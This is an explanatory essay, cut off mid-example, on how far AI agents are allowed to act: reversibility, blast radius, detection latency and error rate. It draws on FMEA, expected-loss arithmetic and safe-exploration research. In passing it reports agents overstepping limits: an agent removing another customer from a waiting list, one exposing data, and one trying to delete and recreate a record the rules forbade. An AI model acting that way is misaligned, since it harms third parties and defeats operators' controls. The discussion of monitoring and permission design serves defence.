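# Reversibility, blast radius and detection latency in deciding what AI agents may do

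## The decision to let an agent act, and the claim about it

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps, choosing what to do next and acting through other software. With the right access, an agent can issue a refund, while a chatbot can only explain how to get one. Each such action is a tool call, in which the model produces a short request, such as an instruction to delete a file or send an email, and a second program, the harness, carries it out and returns the result. The model has no other way to access a file or a bank account, so the harness is the natural place for permission rules.

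The rules matter more as agents do more than read. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, put the share of agents' tools that edit files, run code or move money at 27% in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Somebody, whether a developer with a coding assistant or the IT department of a bank, has to decide what happens when the agent calls one of them. The choices come down to five:

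- allow the call without any check;
- allow it and log it, so that a person can review it later;
- hold it back, for instance by leaving an email in the outbox for ten minutes while there is still time to cancel;
- ask a person to approve it first;
- forbid it.

An agent that must ask before every tool call is of little use, but few people would let one do everything without asking. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for a personal assistant agent, lets tools run freely if they stay inside the agent's own workspace, but requires the user's consent each time for file operations, outbound requests and anything else that reaches further. The rule depends on how far an action reaches, not on how often the agent gets it wrong.

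The harness or the account's permissions must enforce any rule about what the agent may do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a warning in the prompt removes none of the agent's capabilities, so the agent can still break the rule if the model misreads the task or follows hostile text it encounters.

### Four quantities

The error rate is the share of an agent's actions that are wrong, meaning not what the user wanted or would have allowed. A calendar agent that puts three meetings in every hundred on the wrong day has an error rate of 3% for that task. Its error rate for another task may be very different.

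Reversibility covers whether anyone can restore the state before an action, who can do so, and what it would take. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The agent could not put the customer back, but the staff who kept the list perhaps could, so the definition needs to include who can reverse the action.

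Blast radius is everything that one wrong action, or one run of them, can affect before somebody stops it. A wrong price on one invoice affects one customer, but the same error in the firm's price list affects everyone who orders until somebody corrects it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* defines the radius as whatever one mistake can reach before the agent next needs authorization. By that definition, an operator can work out much of the radius in advance from the agent's passwords, file permissions and network connections.

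Detection latency is the time from a wrong action until someone able to respond learns of it. A household that sets up a standing order for the wrong amount may find out only from the next bank statement. An agent's mistake can do considerable harm even when it is caught sooner. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

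A small firm's agent might draft letters and pay invoices, leaving a typo in one draft out of five and sending one payment in ten thousand to the wrong account. No firm would have a person check every letter and let the payments run unchecked, even though the error rate for drafts is two thousand times higher. The typo is in a document that has not left the firm, the next reader will probably see it, and one keystroke removes it. The payment leaves at once. Getting it back depends on the bank and on the stranger who received it, and the firm may learn of the mistake only when the unpaid supplier complains. The payment error does have a small blast radius, since the loss stops at one invoice, unless the mistake is in the supplier's stored bank details, in which case every later payment to that supplier also goes to the wrong account.

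### The weak form and the strong form

The weak form of the claim is that anyone deciding what an agent may do should consider reversibility, blast radius and detection latency along with the error rate. The payment example is nearly enough to establish this, and it is hard to find anyone who disputes it.

The strong form of the claim is that reversibility, blast radius and detection latency should outweigh the error rate. If an action's error rate is low enough to let it run unchecked but the other three factors call for a check, the operator should require one. This is plainly false as a universal rule. A payment that could never go wrong would need no approval, and an agent that botched every small, reversible task would make more work than it saved. So the strong form has to be about the actions agents actually take. The claim is then that the harm done by an error varies so much more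 across these actions than the chance of an error does that sorting them by the three factors gives nearly the same order as sorting them by expected loss, which is roughly the error rate multiplied by the severity.

Stated this way, the claim could turn out to be wrong. It would gain support if error rates for different tool calls differed by no more than a factor of ten or so while the losses differed by factors of thousands. Trials in which the three axes predicted the failures that caused large losses better than the error rate did would also support it. So would evidence that operators can judge the axes beforehand more reliably than they can estimate an error rate, because people can only base a permission rule on what they know when they write it.

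The claim would lose support if agents differed in reliability as widely as actions differ in harm. It would also lose support if most damage came from many small errors, each easy to undo, or if undo procedures failed about as often as the agents they are meant to correct. Collections of incidents are weaker evidence here than they look. Cases such as the PocketOS deletion become known because somebody lost something, while nobody publishes the thousands of harmless errors, so the public record will tend to make severity look decisive whether it is or not.

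### Who holds versions of it

The non-profit Partnership on AI published an early statement of the claim for agents, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, in September 2025, with authors from universities, civil society and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft. The paper addresses the related question of how much automated monitoring an agent needs while it works, with the power to halt it or call a person. The answer depends on three factors: stakes, or how serious the consequences of a failure could be; reversibility, or how easily someone can correct the failure afterwards; and affordances, or what the agent's architecture enables it to do.

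| Factor | More monitoring | Less monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to sensitive personal or financial data; messages that can create legal liability; regulated high-risk fields; health and safety; changes to critical code | Scheduling; summaries; content such as biographies, CVs and websites |
| Reversibility | Financial transactions; deleting or overwriting data; sending communications | Work in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment); outside services that allow reversal under some conditions |
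| Affordances | Free choice and chaining of tools; memory that lasts across sessions; extended planning | Predefined tools and workflows; memory of the current episode only |

None of the framework's three factors is a measured error rate. Affordances come closest, since Partnership on AI expects failures to become subtler and more likely to cascade as an agent's affordances grow. The framework treats detection as the remedy, so detection cannot also measure the danger. By omitting error rates, the framework leans towards the strong form of the claim, but it offers only illustrations and no data on whether the three factors predict harm. Some of its classifications are also rough. For example, it counts overwriting a file as irreversible, although anyone with a backup can restore the old version.

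Governments took up reversibility in 2026. In January, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now at version 1.5. The framework treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. It lists reversibility under impact, along with the agent's access to sensitive data and the scope of its actions. It lists the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task under likelihood. This is the weak form of the claim. Likelihood counts for less in the framework's list of what needs a person's approval. That list includes high-stakes actions, irreversible ones (permanent deletion, communications, payments), atypical behaviour and any limits that users set for themselves. Of these, only atypical behaviour has much to do with the chance of error.

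One of IMDA's case studies comes even closer to the strong form. Dayos, an automation company, replaced its IT help desk software with an agent and sorted every type of support ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. These criteria do not include how often the agent gets that type of ticket wrong. The agent handles password resets, access requests and status inquiries, which make up 60% of tickets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before anything happens, and the agent may not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos justifies the agent's freedom in the first group by saying that every action in it is reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. But revoking access that was granted by mistake does not undo what the holder has already read,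 and up to two weeks can pass before the next audit. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year on licences but no count of errors, so it shows that a company can operate under these rules but not that they are the best ones.

The most widely quoted official text is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the American co-authors, gives the release date as 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to classify agents' actions by "potential impact, likelihood and reversibility", so likelihood remains a criterion. Their examples cover most of the five choices above: comprehensive logs, quarantine for any request to delete audit records, human approval for system resets, and deny lists. They also want designers or operators, never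 the agent, to decide when approval is necessary.

In their conclusion, the agencies ask organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until evaluation methods mature. The web-agent company TinyFish, in *Five Eyes to Enterprises*, took this as an instruction to "design for recovery, not correctness". That goes further than the agencies did. They rank reversibility above efficiency, not above correctness, and a good part of their document is about checking correctness by testing agents and validating their outputs. Other official advice also stops short of TinyFish's reading. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* asks government bodies to make human intervention possible for "irreversible or high-risk actions", and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as DIGIT reported in August, ties the degree of human involvement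 to the consequences of unexpected behaviour.

Researchers have moved toward similar criteria. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures by the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy and the chance of detection before harm occurs. These criteria nearly match the three axes, but the paper presents its ratings as illustrations, not validated scores. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) considered consequences and reversibility, not just the type of action, when they granted permissions. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) takes the most careful approach, sorting tool calls by how far anyone can recover from them. Its central claim is that permission policies can make assumptions about recovery explicit and testable. It does not claim to have shown that such policies reduce real-world harm.

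Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* objects that Singapore's framework still largely depends on someone spotting the high-stakes actions before harm accumulates. If harm builds up across many steps that each look minor, a rule that examines one tool call at a time may allow them all. Checking by error rate has the same problem, but it still limits what good labels on individual actions can achieve.

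### The older root in engineering

Long before there were AI agents, engineers faced a similar problem: many things could go wrong, and they had time to deal with only some of them. One standard answer is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which spread through the aerospace and car industries and reached healthcare in the early 1990s. A team draws a flowchart of the process and lists the ways each step can fail. It then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability of occurrence and detectability, where a high score means the failure is hard to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and starts with the failure that has the highest number.

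Quality America's *Failure Mode Effects and Criticality Analysis* gives the example of a mistyped product ID that causes a firm to ship the wrong product. Occurrence scores 5, and detectability scores 4 because an accounting clerk compares the purchase order with the order form and will probably catch the error before the goods reach the customer. If severity is 6, the risk priority number is 6 × 5 × 4 = 120. If the clerk were removed and detectability rose to 9, the number would be 270, even though the typist would make the error no more often.

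FMEA therefore supports the weak form of the claim, because frequency is one of its three factors. Its factors only partly match those that matter for agents. Detectability in FMEA is the chance of catching a failure, usually before it reaches the customer, whereas detection latency is a length of time. Reversibility has no scale of its own and can only be counted as part of severity.

The standard objection to multiplying the scores is that they are ranks. An 8 for severity is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so a product of such scores has no clear meaning. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, give a simple case. A failure with severity 3, probability 8 and detectability 8 and one with severity 8, probability 3 and detectability 8 both score 192. If each gains one point of severity, the first rises to 256 and the second only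 to 216, so the milder failure now ranks higher. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, found a worse pair under the car industry's own criteria. A hazardous fault that strikes one vehicle in three without warning, and has a fair chance of being caught in the design phase, scores 360, the same as an equally common flaw in fit and finish that is impossible to catch at that stage.

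Wheeler's remedy was to sort by severity first, then use occurrence to break ties, and use detectability only after that. This applies the strong form literally, at least for severity. On his five-point scales, a catastrophic failure that almost never happens and that someone would surely catch (5, 1, 1) outranks a serious one that happens constantly and that nobody would notice (4, 5, 5). Later practice is less rigid. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, the car industry's newer handbook has users look up the three ratings together in a table instead of multiplying them, so low scores on the other two cannot cancel out a high severity. PTC's *Risk Levels* summarises the view of the quality engineer Paul Palady, who would drop detection altogether because it is reactive. That suits a factory part, which has either failed or not, better than an agent, which can go on repeating a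 mistake until someone notices, so that late detection makes the loss larger.

Shebl and colleagues also checked the scores of two hospital teams against three years of incident reports on the same two antibiotics. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least monthly, whereas staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams mostly scored severity at 5 to 7 out of 10, but the reported incidents had all caused minor harm or none. The comparison is rough, because only 13 incidents matched a failure on the teams' lists and hospital staff do not report everything. It suggests that people find error rates hard to guess, but it gives no reason to think they judge consequences more accurately, so it does not support relying less on error rates.

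The objection to multiplying applies to ranks but not to measurements. Errors per thousand actions and pounds lost per error both have a true zero and equal steps, so multiplying them gives the pounds lost per thousand actions.

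## Writing down the expected loss of an action

A figure for pounds lost per error depends on which losses it counts. Some harm happens at once and nobody can restore it, as when an agent emails a trade secret to a competitor. Other harm builds up hour by hour until somebody finds the mistake and repairs it. The repair costs something too, in staff time or refunds. For a single tool call, then:

expected loss = p × (U + H + R)

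Here p is the error rate, U the loss nobody can restore, H the harm that builds up over time and R the cost of repair. If a mistake does h pounds of harm an hour and goes uncorrected for T hours, H is h × T. If the hourly harm changes over time, H is ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt. The whole bracket is the average severity when this action goes wrong.

Suppose a shop's agent updates the price list, and one update in 500 sets a price too low. The wrong price wastes £40 of printed labels and takes £60 of staff time to correct. It also costs £15 an hour in orders that the shop decides to honour, and it stays in place for 20 hours. The severity is 40 + (15 × 20) + 60 = £400, and the expected loss is £400 ÷ 500, or 80p per update.

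Reversibility decides how much of the damage counts as U and how much as R. Blast radius raises h and usually also U, since an error in a price list that serves ten times as many customers loses money about ten times as fast. Detection latency is only part of T. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of failures in services that run AI models, measures the times to detection and mitigation separately, both from the onset of the failure. If the shop's clerk spots the wrong price after two hours but waits 18 more for a manager's password, a faster alarm will save very little.

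Banks have long used a similar formula for loans, multiplying the chance that a borrower defaults by the fraction of the debt the bank would lose and the amount outstanding. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts it to agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius. The probability covers a whole session. If each step has a 0.4% chance of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful step is 4.7% in a session of 12 steps and 9.2% in a session of 24. Doubling the number of steps therefore slightly less than doubles the probability, although the paper describes the growth as faster than proportional.

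Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASEL* that expected losses add up over a run of tool calls, even when errors come in clusters. An operator who only needs the average total loss can therefore estimate each call's expected loss separately and add up the results.

### Why the formula does not favour severity

Halving either the shop's error rate or the severity cuts the expected loss from 80p to 40p per update. Halving only the time to repair has less effect, because the labels and the staff time still cost £100. The severity then falls to £250 and the expected loss to 50p.

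So the formula supports the weak form of the claim but neither supports nor contradicts the strong form, which needs a further premise. One such premise is that severity varies more between actions than the error rate does. Another is that some losses are large enough to destroy the organisation, which makes the average loss a misleading measure. A third is that an operator can inspect whether an action is reversible but can hardly count rare errors, and a fourth is that severity is easier to reduce than the error rate.

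### Whether severity varies more than error rate

The logarithm of expected loss is the sum of the logarithms of error rate and severity, so the factor that varies over more powers of ten has more influence on how actions rank. Suppose error rates typically lie within a factor of 3 of their average and severities within a factor of 30, and that the two are unrelated. On a logarithmic scale, expected loss then has a correlation of 0.95 with severity and 0.31 with error rate, so an operator who sorted actions by severity alone would get nearly the right order. If both factors varied equally on that scale, each correlation would be 0.71, and neither factor alone would rank the actions reliably.

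The small firm's agent drafts letters and pays invoices, and its error rates on the two tasks differ by a factor of 2,000. One letter in five has a typo, so if a typo costs 5p of the next reader's time, the expected loss is 1p per letter. One payment in ten thousand is lost, so the expected loss on a £2,000 invoice is 20p. A lost payment of that size is 40,000 times as costly as a typo, but because it is so much rarer, the expected loss is only 20 times as large. If the typical invoice were £100, the expected loss would be 1p for both tasks, so the case for checking payments more than letters depends on the size of the invoices.

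Zhang and colleagues simulated the choice on a larger scale, with 20 runs of 120,000 test actions. They ranked the actions in three ways, let the safest-ranked ones go ahead unchecked, and measured the average harm per unchecked action over a range of cut-offs. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible consequence, the average harm was 0.01050 when they ranked actions by the estimated chance of error, 0.00593 when they ranked by consequence, and 0.00533 when they ranked by the product of the two. Ranking by consequence alone therefore achieved almost nine-tenths of the reduction in harm that ranking by the product achieved, compared with ranking by chance of error.

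But the result follows partly from the distributions the researchers chose, which gave read-only actions consequences of mostly 0.02 to 0.20 and irreversible ones 0.55 to 1. In the simulation, when Zhang and colleagues gave the top-ranked actions the strongest check available, ranking by consequence produced the fewest runs with a serious failure, 4.4% against 5.8% for the product. Because it ignores the error rate, it also let through many smaller errors, which made total harm about 13% higher.

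### When an average misleads

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to defining risk as probability times consequence because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. They defined risk as a list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and its damage. An analyst can use the list to draw a curve showing the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage. They regarded the whole curve as the risk, not just its mean, which is the expected loss.

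Suppose a firm has £600,000 in reserve and its agent makes 1,000 tool calls a year. If one call in 100 loses £1,000, the expected loss is £10 per call. If instead one call in 100,000 loses £1 million, the expected loss is the same. The frequent small losses cost the firm about £10,000 a year, which it can plan for. The large loss has only about a 1% chance of happening in any given year, but it would exceed the firm's reserves and close it.

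Here halving the error rate is no longer worth as much as halving the severity. If a cap limits the large loss to £500,000, the firm always survives, whereas halving the error rate only halves the chance of bankruptcy. This is a good argument for the strong form, but it applies only to actions that could exhaust the reserves, which most tool calls could not do.

Large losses also make it dangerous to average each factor separately and then multiply the averages. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent, 3% of which came under attack. In an attacked session, the chance of a harmful financial step rose from 0.4% to 18%, the recoverable share of the harm fell from 85% to 25%, and the blast radius grew two and a half times. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session. The true average was higher, at $1,775, because the bad values occurred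 in the same sessions. One session in a thousand lost at least $373,084, or 210 times the average.

The paper states that these parameters are illustrative, and they support the strong form less than the headline ratio suggests. Under attack, the error rate per step rises 45-fold, the unrecoverable share fivefold, and the blast radius two and a half times. The worst sessions are therefore bad largely because the agent makes many more errors. An error rate measured when there is no attack would miss this increase, which is as much a reason to test agents under attack as to limit the damage they can do.

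### Recovery-oriented computing

Computer engineers already had a formula with the same symmetry. They define a system's availability as MTTF ÷ (MTTF + MTTR), where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recovery. A server that fails every 1,000 hours and takes an hour to recover is available 99.9% of the time. Doubling the time between failures cuts downtime as much as halving the recovery time, because availability depends only on the ratio of the two.

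Most engineering effort went into preventing failures until a group at Berkeley and Stanford argued for repairing them faster. *Recovery Oriented Computing* (Patterson and colleagues, 2002) treated hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors as facts to cope with, and concentrated on repair time. The formula gave no reason to prefer faster repair to fewer failures, so the group needed practical reasons, which *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (Fox, 2002) set out.

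One reason was that recovery time is easier to measure than time to failure. Manufacturers quoted mean times to failure of 120 years for disks, and only the largest customers ran enough disks to check that figure. Recovery took hours or days at worst, so anyone could time it. The same argument applies to agents. Showing that an agent's error rate is below one in ten thousand takes tens of thousands of observed actions, but a tester can try an undo the same day.

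A successful trial needs to cover more than the command, however. *Can You Undo It?* lists what a claim of restoration requires: the relevant earlier state, the authority to restore it, a verified recovery path, protection for work done since, and a boundary that keeps out irreversible effects elsewhere. Its experiments found an exception in Git, the version-control program, and restoration that worked differently in different browsers. So an operator can check whether an action is reversible, but only by running the recovery and looking at the result. This check doesn't measure detection latency, because an operator can time the discovery of mistakes only after some have happened or been planted on purpose.

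Another reason was how outages feel to users. In April 2002 a single 280-minute outage at eBay made the news. One six-minute outage a week would have given about the same availability over a year, but Fox thought that probably nobody would have reported it. Kaplan and Garrick's objection applies here too, with short recovery keeping each loss small.

Fox reported that restarting only the faulty parts of a satellite ground station made recovery three to four times faster, even though the software was still imperfect. It is doubtful that recovery can be improved as easily for agents at present. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back what an agent had done. Those are mostly research works, and commercial products may do better, but an operator cannot assume that an agent's actions can be rolled back. By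 contrast, a newer model may lower the error rate for every task at once without any work on recovery.

Spending more on a safeguard also brings diminishing returns. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the first unit of review capacity reduced the 99th-percentile loss per session by $4,056, and the last reduced it by $589. When every safeguard behaves like this, it makes sense to spend some of the budget on each, and the strong form holds only where recovery starts out neglected.

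The precedent is also limited because the availability formula has no equivalent of U, the loss that nobody can restore. The formula covers outages, which end once the server is running again, but it can't measure the loss from an email that reached the wrong person.

### Finding the mistake before the undo expires

An undo helps only if somebody learns of the mistake within the undo window, although most lists of risk factors treat reversibility and detection latency separately. Nagaraj and Lee combine the two by multiplying the chance of detecting a harm in time by the chance of repairing it once detected. If staff catch 80% of wrong orders before dispatch and manage to cancel 90% of those, the firm recovers 72% of its wrong orders.

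*EnvOS* (2026) tests agents that operate ordinary software through its screens. In a small demonstration, the test system altered a value that an agent had entered in a clinic's application. The agent noticed every time. It recovered in all seven runs where it could still revise the entry, but in none of the three where the change came at the moment of submission, after which the application allowed no amendments. It tried to delete the record and create a new one, which the rules forbade, though it could have reported the problem instead. Ten runs are too few to give a rate, but they show that an agent can notice a mistake and still be unable to undo it.

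Suppose detection times follow an exponential distribution, so that an undetected mistake has the same chance of being found in the next hour no matter how long ago it was made. The share of mistakes found after the undo window closes is then e^(−w/m), where w is the length of the window and m is the mean time to detection. Assuming a mean of 4.2 days, about 19% of mistakes are found too late with a 7-day window and about 79% with a 1-day window.

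| Mean time to detection | Missed by a 1-day window | Missed by a 7-day window | Missed by a 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 37% | 0.1% | practically none |
| 4.2 days | 79% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 30 days | 97% | 79% | 37% |

The share of mistakes found too late to undo depends only on the ratio of the undo window to the mean detection time, so an operator can reduce it by lengthening the window or detecting mistakes sooner. To keep that share to no more than one in a hundred, the window has to be 4.6 times the mean. If the mean is 4.2 days, the undo has to stay available for 19 days. If the window is fixed at 7 days, the mean has to fall to about a day and a half.

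Real detection times vary widely. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorts AI failures into those that set off an alert within minutes, those that come to light in hours or days, and silent ones that last weeks or months. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) followed a single assistant whose silent failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

Such a mixture can change the share of mistakes that an undo window misses even if the mean stays the same, so the average detection time alone is a poor guide to how long an undo should remain available. Suppose nine mistakes in ten come to light after an hour on average and the tenth after about 42 days, with detection times exponentially distributed within each group. The overall mean is still 4.2 days, but a 1-day window now misses about 10% of mistakes instead of 79%, and a 7-day window misses 8.5% instead of 19%. Extending the window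 from a day to a week hardly helps, because the remaining mistakes typically go unnoticed for weeks. The operator would do better to find out why those mistakes take so long to detect.

### Harm that grows and harm that is already final

The shop's wrong price cost a steady £15 an hour, but some mistakes do more damage each day they go uncorrected, for example when other agents copy a wrong figure into their own work. If such an error does £100 of damage on its first day and the daily damage doubles after that, four days cost 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = £1,500, while two days cost £300. Halving the time to repair cuts the harm to a fifth, whereas halving the error rate would only halve it. Under the formula, the case for early detection is strongest when harm grows this way.

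When damage grows exponentially and detection times are exponentially distributed, the expected loss can be infinite. Damage that doubles daily grows at a rate of ln 2, or about 0.69, per day, while detection removes a fraction 1/m of the remaining mistakes per day, where m is the mean time to detection in days. If damage grows faster than mistakes are found, the few that go undetected for a long time do so much damage that the average is infinite. For damage that doubles daily, this happens once the mean time to detection reaches 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 days. At a mean of 4.2 days, only a limit on how far the damage can spread keeps the expected loss finite. For an error that spreads this fast, capping the blast radius can reduce the expected loss more than a moderate improvement in detection.

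At the other extreme, the whole loss happens at once and nobody can reduce it afterwards. H and R are then zero, the formula shrinks to p × U, and T has disappeared from it. An alarm one second after the event is worth no more than one a year later, except as a lesson for next time. (If an agent publishes a password, finding out quickly does help, because someone can change it. That loss was not yet final.)

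Nagaraj and Lee state this as a theorem. They require that the worst 1% of sessions lose no more than $2,500 on average. In the worst attack they consider, 0.59% of sessions include an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000. Those sessions make up more than half of the worst 1%, so its average loss is at least $29,000 however much the operator spends on detection and undo. The proof assumes that neither review nor reversibility affects this class of transfer, and the conclusion adds little to that assumption beyond the figures.

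In their simulation without it, a reviewer saw the riskiest actions before they took effect and blocked 90% of the harmful ones. This still left about 6.6 irreversible losses per 10,000 sessions, or about 660 a year for a firm that runs a million sessions annually. At that volume, the operator has to remove the agent's ability to make such transfers or cap their size.

For an action of this kind, the error rate becomes central again. Unless the operator can shrink U in advance, the only way to reduce the expected loss is to make the mistake less likely, with a better agent or a check before the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise concludes that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it should have before it runs. The three axes identify the actions that need this treatment, but the expected loss then depends on how often the agent and its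 checks fail.

### The value of waiting

A check before an irreversible action delays it, and economists worked out in the 1970s what such a delay is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied natural areas that developers might destroy. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not risk-averse.

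Waiting keeps a choice open. In an example from OECD's *Quasi-option value*, clearing a forest is worth 140, while keeping it may turn out to be worth either 320 or 60. Someone who waits to find out can pick the better use in either case, but clearing the forest at the start rules out keeping it if that turns out to be worth more. Comparing averages on the first day leaves out this difference.

The same arithmetic applies to a tool call. Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 50.

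- Acting now yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.
- Waiting until the operator knows which case applies, at a cost of 1, yields 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.
- Acting with an instant undo that costs 2 when needed yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8.

An operator who compares acting now only with never acting, which yields 0, will act now and settle for 4. Waiting adds another 4, and would be worthwhile at any cost below 5, the expected loss it avoids. The undo does slightly better than waiting because its cost arises only in the one case in ten that goes wrong, while the cost of waiting arises every time.

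That advantage depends on finding the mistake in time. If a share q of mistakes is found only after the undo has expired, and each of those costs the full 50, the third option yields 8.8 − 4.8q, which is worse than waiting once q exceeds one in six. With the assumed mean detection time of 4.2 days, 19% of mistakes are found too late for a 7-day undo window, and the yield drops to 7.9, just below the 8 from waiting. A 1-day window lowers it to 5.0. In both cases the operator should prefer a check beforehand, even though the action is nominally reversible.

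Economists have argued about how general the result is. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains that the original proofs cover all-or-nothing choices and linear benefits. Later work found conditions under which the prospect of learning more could justify a larger commitment now, though Narain and colleagues consider the genuine exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. Most tool calls are all-or-nothing, since an agent either sends the email or does not. The dispute could matter when an agent chooses the size of a trade or an order.

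Delay also gains nothing if no further information will arrive, and it can do harm of its own, as the OECD notes. Sending an approval request to someone who knows no more than the agent lowers the expected yield by 1, from 4 to 3, and still leaves the one-in-ten chance of losing 50. If the held action is a fix for a security hole, the hole also stays open while the request waits.

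## How research on side effects and safe exploration defines an undoable action

The value of waiting depends on knowing which actions are irreversible. Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, have tried to define such actions precisely enough for a program to recognise them.

A reinforcement learning agent moves through a series of states, such as the positions of a robot and every object in its room. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to a new state and earns a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Over many attempts, the agent changes its policy to earn more total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for about 90% as much as the same reward now (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

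Most exploration methods assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Under that assumption, Moldovan and Abbeel write in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Few real machines meet it. For example, a model helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot try again.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent choose only among policies that keep a way back. Imagine that somebody recalls the agent at a random moment and it then switches to a return policy. Its exploration is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

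average over possible worlds of Pr(the agent gets back to its starting state after the recall) ≥ δ

The user picks δ, for example 0.98. The average covers all the possible worlds, weighted by how likely each seems, because the agent does not know exactly how its world works.

The agent has to use the same return policy in all of those worlds. Suppose a robot knows that exactly one of two paths leads home but cannot tell which. A way back exists, but any plan the robot commits to works only half the time, so the trip is 50% safe. It is like having two backups, one of them corrupt, and time to restore only one.

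The planner also cannot average the possible worlds before planning. If there is a 50% chance that a rover can climb a slope, it will succeed either every time or never. A planner that uses the average treats each attempt as a new coin toss and concludes that the rover will eventually get up. Likewise, retrying an undo command does not help if it failed because of a missing permission.

Moldovan and Abbeel also show that safety is a property of a whole policy. In one of their examples, two policies take the same action in the same state, yet one is safe at the 80% level and the other always ends in a dead end. A permission rule that labels each tool call separately cannot distinguish between two such policies.

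Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists can take impractically long, so the method enforces a stricter condition that is quicker to check. It was tested on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could go down slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter craters it would struggle to leave. Without a safety condition, it soon got stuck in one and scored 3,214 for reducing uncertainty about the terrain. It scored 7,680 with δ at 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. Even the strictest setting more than doubled the score achieved without a safety condition, but that was only about a fifth of the score at 0.70. These results come from a single simulated site.

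Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, had the agent learn the way back by practice. It alternates between a policy that does the task and a reset policy that restores the starting state. Before each action a of the task policy in state s, the program estimates Q_reset(s, a), the reward that the reset policy could expect afterwards, and allows the action only if

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

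If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, Q_reset is the estimated probability that the reset will work. When this probability is too low, the agent abandons the task and resets at once. A person has to step in only after the reset policy has failed N times in a row.

Raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced these manual resets by 78% without slowing learning in a gridworld, a board on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. A simulated robot arm that pushed a puck eventually earned the same reward as one trained in the usual way, with half the manual resets. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as its usually trained counterpart and earned more reward, because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

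The agent still has to get stuck in a dangerous state, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid that state. Eysenbach and colleagues also note that their method treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a wine glass or pushed a block out of reach. The rule therefore doesn't account for severity, but it does depend on an error rate, 1 − Q_reset, which is the chance that the undo fails.

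### Counting the states an action puts out of reach

A rule that the agent must always be able to return to the starting state is too strict for some tasks and too loose for others. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. And once a robot has broken one vase, it can no longer return to the starting state, so the rule gives it no reason to avoid breaking ninety-nine more.

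They replaced the rule with a penalty that grows with the damage. Let reach(x, y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. Without discounting it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it cannot. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state ten steps away counts as 0.90, so an action that merely makes a state slower to reach also costs something, much as repair does in the expected loss formula. The relative reachability penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state b, averaging over all states x:

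d(s, b) = (1 ÷ number of states) × Σₓ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

The agent then maximises its reward minus β × d, where β sets how much the penalty matters.

In a simple example, a robot is in a room of three by three squares with a box in the middle. It can push the box but not pull it. The box can be on any of the nine squares and the robot on any of the other eight, so the room has 72 states. The robot can reach all of them from the start.

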